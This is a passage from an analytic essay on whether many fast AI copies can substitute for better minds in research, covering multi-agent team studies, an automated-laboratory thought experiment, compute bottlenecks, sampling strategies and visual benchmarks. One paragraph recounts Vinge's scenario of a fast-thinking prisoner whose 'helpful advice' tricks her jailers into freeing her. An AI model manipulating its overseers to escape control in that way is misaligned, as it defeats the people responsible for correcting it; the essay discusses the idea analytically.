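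The main result of that study is that team size matters. Wang and colleagues gave 100 agents twelve tasks in which a program could score every attempt, and let the members of each team share their findings in a forum. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone on ten of the twelve tasks. On the four tasks where they also tried a single team of 100, the ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. The single team also did worse with 100 members than with 64 on all four. Members copied one another too readily. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted a colleague's new best solution as their own within ten minutes. In the largest teams, though, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so poor record-keeping may explain part of the loss.

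OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a much larger group, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts at 10,000 agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to explore different approaches, then passed the most useful ideas from each group on to others. In 88 hours the agents on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens of text and sent 2.7 million messages. They talked to one another sparingly, sending about one message for every 50,000 tokens they produced.

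If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they did as much work as one agent would do in a century, but one agent might have needed less time to make the same progress. If λ was 0.5, the group progressed only a hundred times as fast as one agent would have, and one agent could have finished in a year. Only runs with fewer agents could show whether a year or a century is the better estimate.

The same gap affects other very large runs. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how the coding company Cursor had thousands of agents work on a web browser for a week. The agents wrote the vast majority of the changes and the code mostly worked, though Lin expected imperfections. Lin's earlier post about the same research, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported over a million lines of code. Lines of code measure effort, and a smaller team might have written a better browser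 with fewer.

### Three laboratories with the same computing

A real population of AI researchers would differ from human staff in speed, numbers and quality at once. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to judge the combined effect by imagining three AI laboratories with the same total computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a chip widely used for AI.

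| | Slow laboratory | Normal laboratory | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

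The automated laboratory's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. The slow laboratory's staff have an enormous number of chips but only a week to use them. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that the normal laboratory would match the slow one's progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from the normal laboratory to the automated one is about as large, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks the slow laboratory would be badly handicapped, but the automated one would gain little, has to explain why returns to labour should run out at exactly the human level.

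They allow for duplication by making the second step in staff much bigger than the first. The fivefold increase from 800 people to 4,000 multiplies effective labour by about three at λ = 0.7. The 50-fold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 also multiplies it by about three, because they use λ = 0.3 for that step. On these figures, the automated laboratory has about 160 times as much effective labour as the normal one, even before counting its better staff, and nearly all of that comes from speed. A 20-fold gain in progress therefore assumes that a shortage of computing wastes most of the extra labour. They also assume that somebody has solved the problem of AI researchers thinking too much alike.

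The best objection in the comments is that the slow laboratory suffers for a reason that doesn't apply in reverse to the automated one. The slow laboratory has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody today knows how to use so many because existing methods suit existing ratios of staff to chips. If AI research had always worked under these conditions, people would have automated more of their experiments and learned to train large models in a day. Such a laboratory would still be slower than a normal one, but the commenter couldn't guess by how much. Some of the tenfold handicap therefore comes from a lack of time to adapt, and that part doesn't imply a speedup for the automated laboratory, which never had this handicap.

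Another commenter expected a tenfold gain rather than a 20-fold one, because a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Someone replied that the AI researchers would also be 50 times faster. Even at λ = 0.4, about the harshest value this person had heard of, 50 times as many workers would be worth a further fivefold gain in speed.

A third objection was that ten times as many chips can't always make a training run ten times faster, because the chips have to exchange data. The slow laboratory might therefore fail in its week for reasons unrelated to its staff. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this problem, but the commenter found that hard, and the problem had been the main influence on his intuition. The argument rests on intuition, so it is weaker if that intuition responds to the wrong feature of the example.

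### Whether researchers can replace computing

The automated laboratory's gains depend largely on whether extra thought can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Researchers might be able to design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But if they have to test every promising idea at full scale, a million researchers would be waiting for the same machines.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of four AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company can replace one input with another. If computing stays fixed, adding researchers can raise output without limit when the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a ceiling when it is below 1. Suppose researchers and computing start out equally important and the number of researchers grows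 a thousandfold. Effective research then grows about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, at most doubles with an elasticity of 0.5, and doesn't grow at all with an elasticity of zero.

The estimates were at opposite extremes. The elasticity was 2.58 in a model based on total research computing. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a model based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest AI models. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of them, so computing seems to replace staff in the first model. The conclusion reverses in the second model because the largest AI models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

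Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. They had only 27 yearly observations, and for lack of better data they assumed every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The second model also assumes that AI researchers are no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If extra thinking time improved their predictions, the ceiling would rise.

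The question was still open a year later, when *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) called the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if research experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it isn't clear that they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that computing power could also run short elsewhere, because AI researchers need chips to run and their discoveries need chips for training new models. Unlike human researchers, each extra AI copy therefore competes with experiments for chips.

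*Athanor* (2026) gives a detailed record of AI agents doing this kind of work. For about four days, they ran experiments on improving language models through further training. They spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning. A typical agent turn took four seconds, while a training job took 1.6 hours. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast reasoning would have sped up the project by less than 4%. More agents would have needed more chips, which accounted for about $10,800 of the $11,800 cost. The agents could have gained most by using the wait to choose better experiments. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup depends on gains of this kind.

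### Losses that copies could avoid

Some of the losses in human groups come from human limitations that AIs would not share. Copies of a trained scientist can skip her education and the months a newcomer needs to learn how a particular team works. Trammell points out that AI researchers can start with the same working context and share code and experimental records in full. He expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together usefully. That jump would raise the limit on useful group size but not remove it.

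Copies may also waste less effort on rivalry. Trammell notes that AI models presumably won't be tempted to leave a company and start a competitor, and that in some economic models this alone would speed up technology enormously. Whether copies of a person would also avoid rivalry depends on what she wants. If she wants a cure for malaria, all her copies share that goal, but if she wants to be the one who discovers it, each copy has a reason to hide her results from the rest. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained avoids this conflict because every member of the company received the same reward.

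Copies of an AI model start out more prone to shared mistakes than people are. Trammell says that even if every instance of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this to change, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain, and AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones. Varying prompts and training seeds has not helped much, but these are small changes. A fast copy that had spent years of its own time in another field, with different colleagues and problems, might develop habits of thought that the other copies lack.

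## Whether speed and numbers can make up for a limit on quality

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running extremely fast, could reach a human insight through "a thousand years of doggy living". At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge didn't answer the question, but he clearly expected the answer to be no.

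Vernor Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for something more, which he found hard to describe. He thought even the weak kind could be dangerous. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than her jailers would, within a few years of her own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set her free. Each of those years would last about 32 seconds for the jailers.

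The world's dogs together live hundreds of millions of years of dog life every year, and this has not brought them any human insight either. Vinge's case differs slightly, because a thousand-year-old dog would remember its own life, while puppies inherit almost nothing of what their parents learned. But the old dog would still have no language in which to record an idea and return to it. The scientist from the opening example has language, and a thousand years of human work has often led to insights that nobody had at the start.

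Another worry is that some insights may be as far beyond us as ours are beyond dogs. Whether this matters depends on what kind of limit the sceptic has in mind. If no possible mind can be much better than a human one, fast copies of human minds would not be missing any insights that a better mind could supply. If better minds are possible but we can't work out how to make one, the fast copies could lack insights that a better mind would have, just as dogs lack ours.

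### What a fast mind could build

Bostrom claims that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach. This suggests an answer to Vinge's example of the sped-up dog, because a fast mind that can't have a certain insight might build a mind that can. Vinge says in an aside that a dog's mind might achieve something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The dog couldn't do the rewiring, but human engineers running at high speed might be able to rewire minds like their own.

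A true ceiling on quality rules this out, because there is no better mind to build. The fast mind could still copy itself, and the copies could find ways to run faster, but neither could become much better at thinking. We then have to judge speed and numbers by what fast or numerous minds can achieve directly, with whatever tools they can make. Those tools could include telescopes, simulators and programs that do one job very well.

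In principle, a person with a pencil could carry out every step of any computer program, including a program for a mind far better than hers. If she worked fast enough, she would produce the better mind's answers at a useful pace, though she might understand none of them. So a fast enough mind could do whatever a better one does if somebody gave it the program. The difficulty is finding that program, unless intelligence has a true ceiling, in which case no such program exists.

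Many poor attempts can add up to a large improvement if something sorts the good from the bad. Natural selection turned minds no better than a dog's into human minds without any insight, through an enormous number of small changes, of which it kept the ones that helped animals survive. Vinge describes the world as its own simulator in natural selection, and says that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if's" in their heads.

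### Trying again and again

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance *q* of success, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

| Chance per attempt (*q*) | 1,000 attempts | A million attempts | 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
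| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what the scientist's million copies could do in the time she takes to make one attempt. Each copy runs a hundred times faster than she does, so together they could make 100 million attempts. Speed and numbers are very good at turning a small chance of success into a large one, but they don't help if each attempt has no chance of succeeding.

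An average success rate doesn't show whether more attempts will help. A mind that succeeds in 10% of its attempts may have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case 50 attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. Or it may always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case further attempts add nothing.

Real results lie in between. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 167 programming problems. On average, a single attempt solved 62.2% of them. When the model made eight attempts at each problem and the researchers used a full set of tests to pick a working program, it solved 77.8%, or 130 problems. If every attempt at every problem had a 62.2% chance of success, all eight would almost never fail. All eight failed on 37 problems, so the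 model's chance on those was probably much lower, and on some it may have been zero.

The accuracy of the tests matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose that one attempt in a million is right, and that a checker wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a thousand. A million attempts then produce about one right answer and a thousand wrong ones that pass the check. To be useful, the checker has to accept wrong answers less often than right ones occur. Proof-checking programs such as Lean come close to that, which helps explain why large numbers of AI agents have done so well in mathematics.

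A group without a checker can vote, but a vote favours the most common answer, so an idea that occurs to one copy in a million loses. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* thinks human science already has this problem. He says the world may have a thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth century, but it doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. He blames a shortage of attention rather than talent, because each researcher can read only so many papers and mostly reads ones that are already well known. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. His first experiment was simple, and each one after it was much harder. A third reader complained that the record fits both explanations.

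The Mozart example also points to a disadvantage of copying. A larger population will contain more exceptional people because people vary, but making a million copies of a good scientist won't produce a genius.

### A counterexample that guessing would miss

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. In its usual form, it says that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the rule, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the rule can be reversed. That condition guarantees that the rule never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, and the conjecture says that this is also true of distant points.

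Alpöge's rule has three variables and sends (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it cannot be reversed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge said Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that work by Claude Fable, an AI system, had led to the rule. They confirmed the example with the proof checker Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

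Checking the example takes a short calculation, but finding it is another matter. On the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The rule consists of three formulas, and the most complicated is a polynomial of degree seven. A polynomial of that kind has 120 adjustable coefficients, which makes 360 for all three. But the determinant can have 1,329 coefficients that must all come to zero. (Tao gives 1,299, a slip that doesn't affect his point.)

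By a rough calculation, speed would help a blind search very little. Every coefficient in Alpöge's rule is a whole number between −12 and 12, and there are about 10^503 ways to choose 360 such coefficients. Someone who knew in advance that only 16 of them were not zero would still face more than 10^49 possibilities. A million computers, each testing a trillion possibilities per second, would need about 10^24 years to check them all. Other counterexamples exist, including ones obtained by rescaling the variables, but they would have to be extraordinarily common to make the search feasible.

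Tao's explanation makes the example look much less like a lucky guess. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. Multiplication therefore already sends three points to one. Tao then splits the rest of the problem into separate goals, though he still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the last step works.

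Starting from this structure leaves far fewer possibilities to consider than filling in coefficients at random. The value of *q* depends on where a mind looks, which depends largely on the mind's quality. The example doesn't show that Claude Fable thinks better than a mathematician, since Tao could explain the structure within a day or so. A fast mind of ordinary quality might try hundreds of such ideas, but only if it is good enough to come up with them.

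### How much a doubling of thought is worth

Where *q* is above zero, researchers can measure how much extra thinking it takes to match a better mind. Thinking ten times faster has a clear meaning, but being ten times better does not, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, so in practice people compare scores.

By a common rule of thumb, doubling a chess program's thinking time adds roughly 50 to 70 Elo points, and less once the program already searches deeply. Rybka's 400-point lead over Chessmaster would then equal six to eight doublings, so Chessmaster would have needed a computer some 50 to 250 times as fast to catch up. By that measure, a hundredfold gain in speed can make up for a substantial gap in quality. Extra speed helps less near perfect play, where a longer search has few mistakes left to correct.

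Gains on Chollet's ARC puzzles took more computing. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first edition of the test, ARC-AGI-1. With 172 times as much computing, most of it spent on more attempts at each puzzle, it scored 87.5%. That is about seven and a half doublings, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points per doubling. A year later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at about $12 a puzzle, compared with an estimated $4,500 a puzzle for o3's higher score. Chips did not become hundreds of times cheaper in a year, so most of the saving must have come from better models and better ways of running them. If a ceiling had prevented those improvements, scores this high would still require the expensive method.

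### Longer reasoning or more attempts

A language model can spend extra computing on one long chain of reasoning, as a faster mind would, or on several short attempts, as a group would. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and showed that for certain networks one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones. A path with 20 forks, each with two branches, illustrates how this can happen. In a long chain, the model can try one branch, reach a dead end and turn back. In a short attempt with room for only one guess at each fork, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right every time.

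Other experiments from 2025 also mostly favour long chains, but by less. In *L1* (2025), voting among several answers was almost always worse than longer reasoning that produced the same amount of text, although voting raised some models' scores by more than 10%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested whether models could carry out many steps without losing track, Google's Gemma 3 gained only slightly from voting at each step and much more from reasoning before it answered.

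Gu and colleagues found the opposite when a model answered a question, saw its answer and answered again. On competition mathematics and programming, separate attempts did better than the same number of successive ones. The researchers first suspected that voting gave separate attempts an advantage, but successive attempts still did worse when both used the same selection method. They then suspected the longer text the model had to read, but adding as much as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question did not worsen its performance.

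Successive attempts seem to have done worse mainly because the models stopped exploring. Once they could see earlier answers, they thought for much less time and often changed little. On a problem whose answer was 735, one model gave 147 on its seventh attempt and again on its eighth, with almost the same reasoning. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) nevertheless found that successive attempts beat separate ones. The results may differ because it compared them at equal computing and gave more weight to confident answers, whereas Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, and the successive ones involved less thinking.

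A fast mind would therefore gain most if it could both sustain a long argument and abandon it to start again. People can do both, but they sometimes misjudge which to do.

Quick and reasoned attempts can also differ in the time and energy they use. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared two versions of the same model, one trained to reason at length and one not, on programming tests. Neither approach was consistently better. On one test, eight quick attempts scored within 0.2 percentage points of a single reasoned attempt, using less than half the time and energy. On another, the quick attempts scored 1.3 points higher with about the same time and energy.

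*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) shows why developers run several chains of reasoning in parallel even where longer reasoning works. In competitive programming, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the length of the reasoning doubled. But with the standard design, doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples one kind of computation, while running two separate chains only doubles it. With answers averaging 100,000 tokens, one training step took four hours on 256 chips. The researchers instead split the reasoning among several threads that checked and revised their own work, which allowed the system to use more than ten times as many tokens in total.

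### When more thought does not help

People easily answer the questions in Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test from Google. In one, they count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, they name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in four tries, then built families of four similar questions around them.

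The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every question in a family correctly every time. So these models could answer the questions, but not reliably, and a checker with a few retries would fix most of their errors.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols. This may be because the model reasons only about what it has already taken from the picture. If it has missed the steam above a mug, it can think for an hour about the number of mugs and still be wrong. Unlike the video of the falling apple, the picture contains the evidence, but the model can't access it.

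Harder visual tests suggest that some of these failures would persist through a great many retries. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models had three tries at each question and averaged only 16% on counting. On 61.8% of the counting questions, no model succeeded, not even the recent GPT-6 Astra. A group made up of all those models would therefore have had no correct answer to choose from on most of the counting questions. Three tries are too few, however, to distinguish a zero chance of success from a chance of one in a hundred.

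*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models from the first half of that year on tasks that require examining a picture piece by piece. With reasoning set to maximum effort, the best model solved nine of 85 questions, while three people averaged 96%. The models mostly solved different questions, so a group of them with a checker to pick out correct answers would have done better than any single model. But because no model solved more than nine, all six together could have solved at most 54.

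None of this shows a permanent limit on machines. Google's launch note, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports that leading models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months. That progress came with new models. The scientist's copies would also have an advantage here, since they would see as well as she does. They would be stuck only where human perception or reasoning has a similar gap, and people may have trouble noticing such gaps in themselves.

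### Five hundred things at once

People can hold only about seven items in mind at a time. Towell argues, against Chollet, that a notebook doesn't remove this limit, because its owner can store 500 facts in it but still has to consider them about seven at a time, and so may miss a pattern that appears only in the whole set. He gives the protein-folding problem that AlphaFold solved as an example.

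Such patterns do exist. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. Someone who looks at seven switches, or even at 499, learns nothing about the lamp. But a person who knows the rule can apply it by going along the row and remembering only "odd" or "even". If she suspects a rule of this type, she can also find out which switches matter by recording several hundred examples and solving the resulting equations. That takes tens of millions of small steps, which she could finish in about a year at one step a second without sleep. A copy of her running a hundred times faster would finish within a week.

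A computer running AlphaFold does something similar. It breaks the work into simple operations that each combine only a few numbers, and someone with a notebook could do them one by one. If a prediction took a trillion operations, a person doing one a second would need about 32,000 years, and a mind a million times faster would need 12 days. Neither would be able to picture the protein's shape from doing the arithmetic. Towell is therefore more convincing about understanding than about results.

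He also weakens his case by describing a second, unconscious part of the mind, which recognises faces and has no sharp limit on how complicated a pattern it can detect. He suggests that we experience a hunch when it detects something too complicated to put into words, as when a chess grandmaster senses a good move without being able to say why. If so, a fast scientist who spent centuries of her own time looking at proteins might develop a feel for them that no one has had time to acquire.

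A collective of people with ordinary working memories faces a harder version of the problem. A million minds can hold seven million items between them, but no one mind sees them all together. If they divided up the search and each examined a hundred combinations a second, they could check all of the roughly 1.5 million billion ways to choose seven variables from 500 in under six months. They would find any pattern that shows up in seven variables or fewer, but they would miss the lamp. A million minds that could each hold eight items would need 29 years to search all the groups of eight at the same rate, so a slightly larger working memory doesn't help a blind search much either.

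The group would do better to write a program that learns the pattern, as people did with AlphaFold. Towell himself says that humans with ordinary working memories can build systems that combine far more variables than they can. If AlphaFold counts as a better mind than ours in its field, human-level minds have already built something above the supposed ceiling there. If it is only a tool, a ceiling on minds doesn't stop fast or numerous ones from making more tools like it. Towell still worries that nobody can follow the tool's reasoning. For a protein, a laboratory can determine the real shape and compare it with the prediction. Where no such check exists, a million people who can't follow the reasoning can hardly judge better than one whether to trust the answer.
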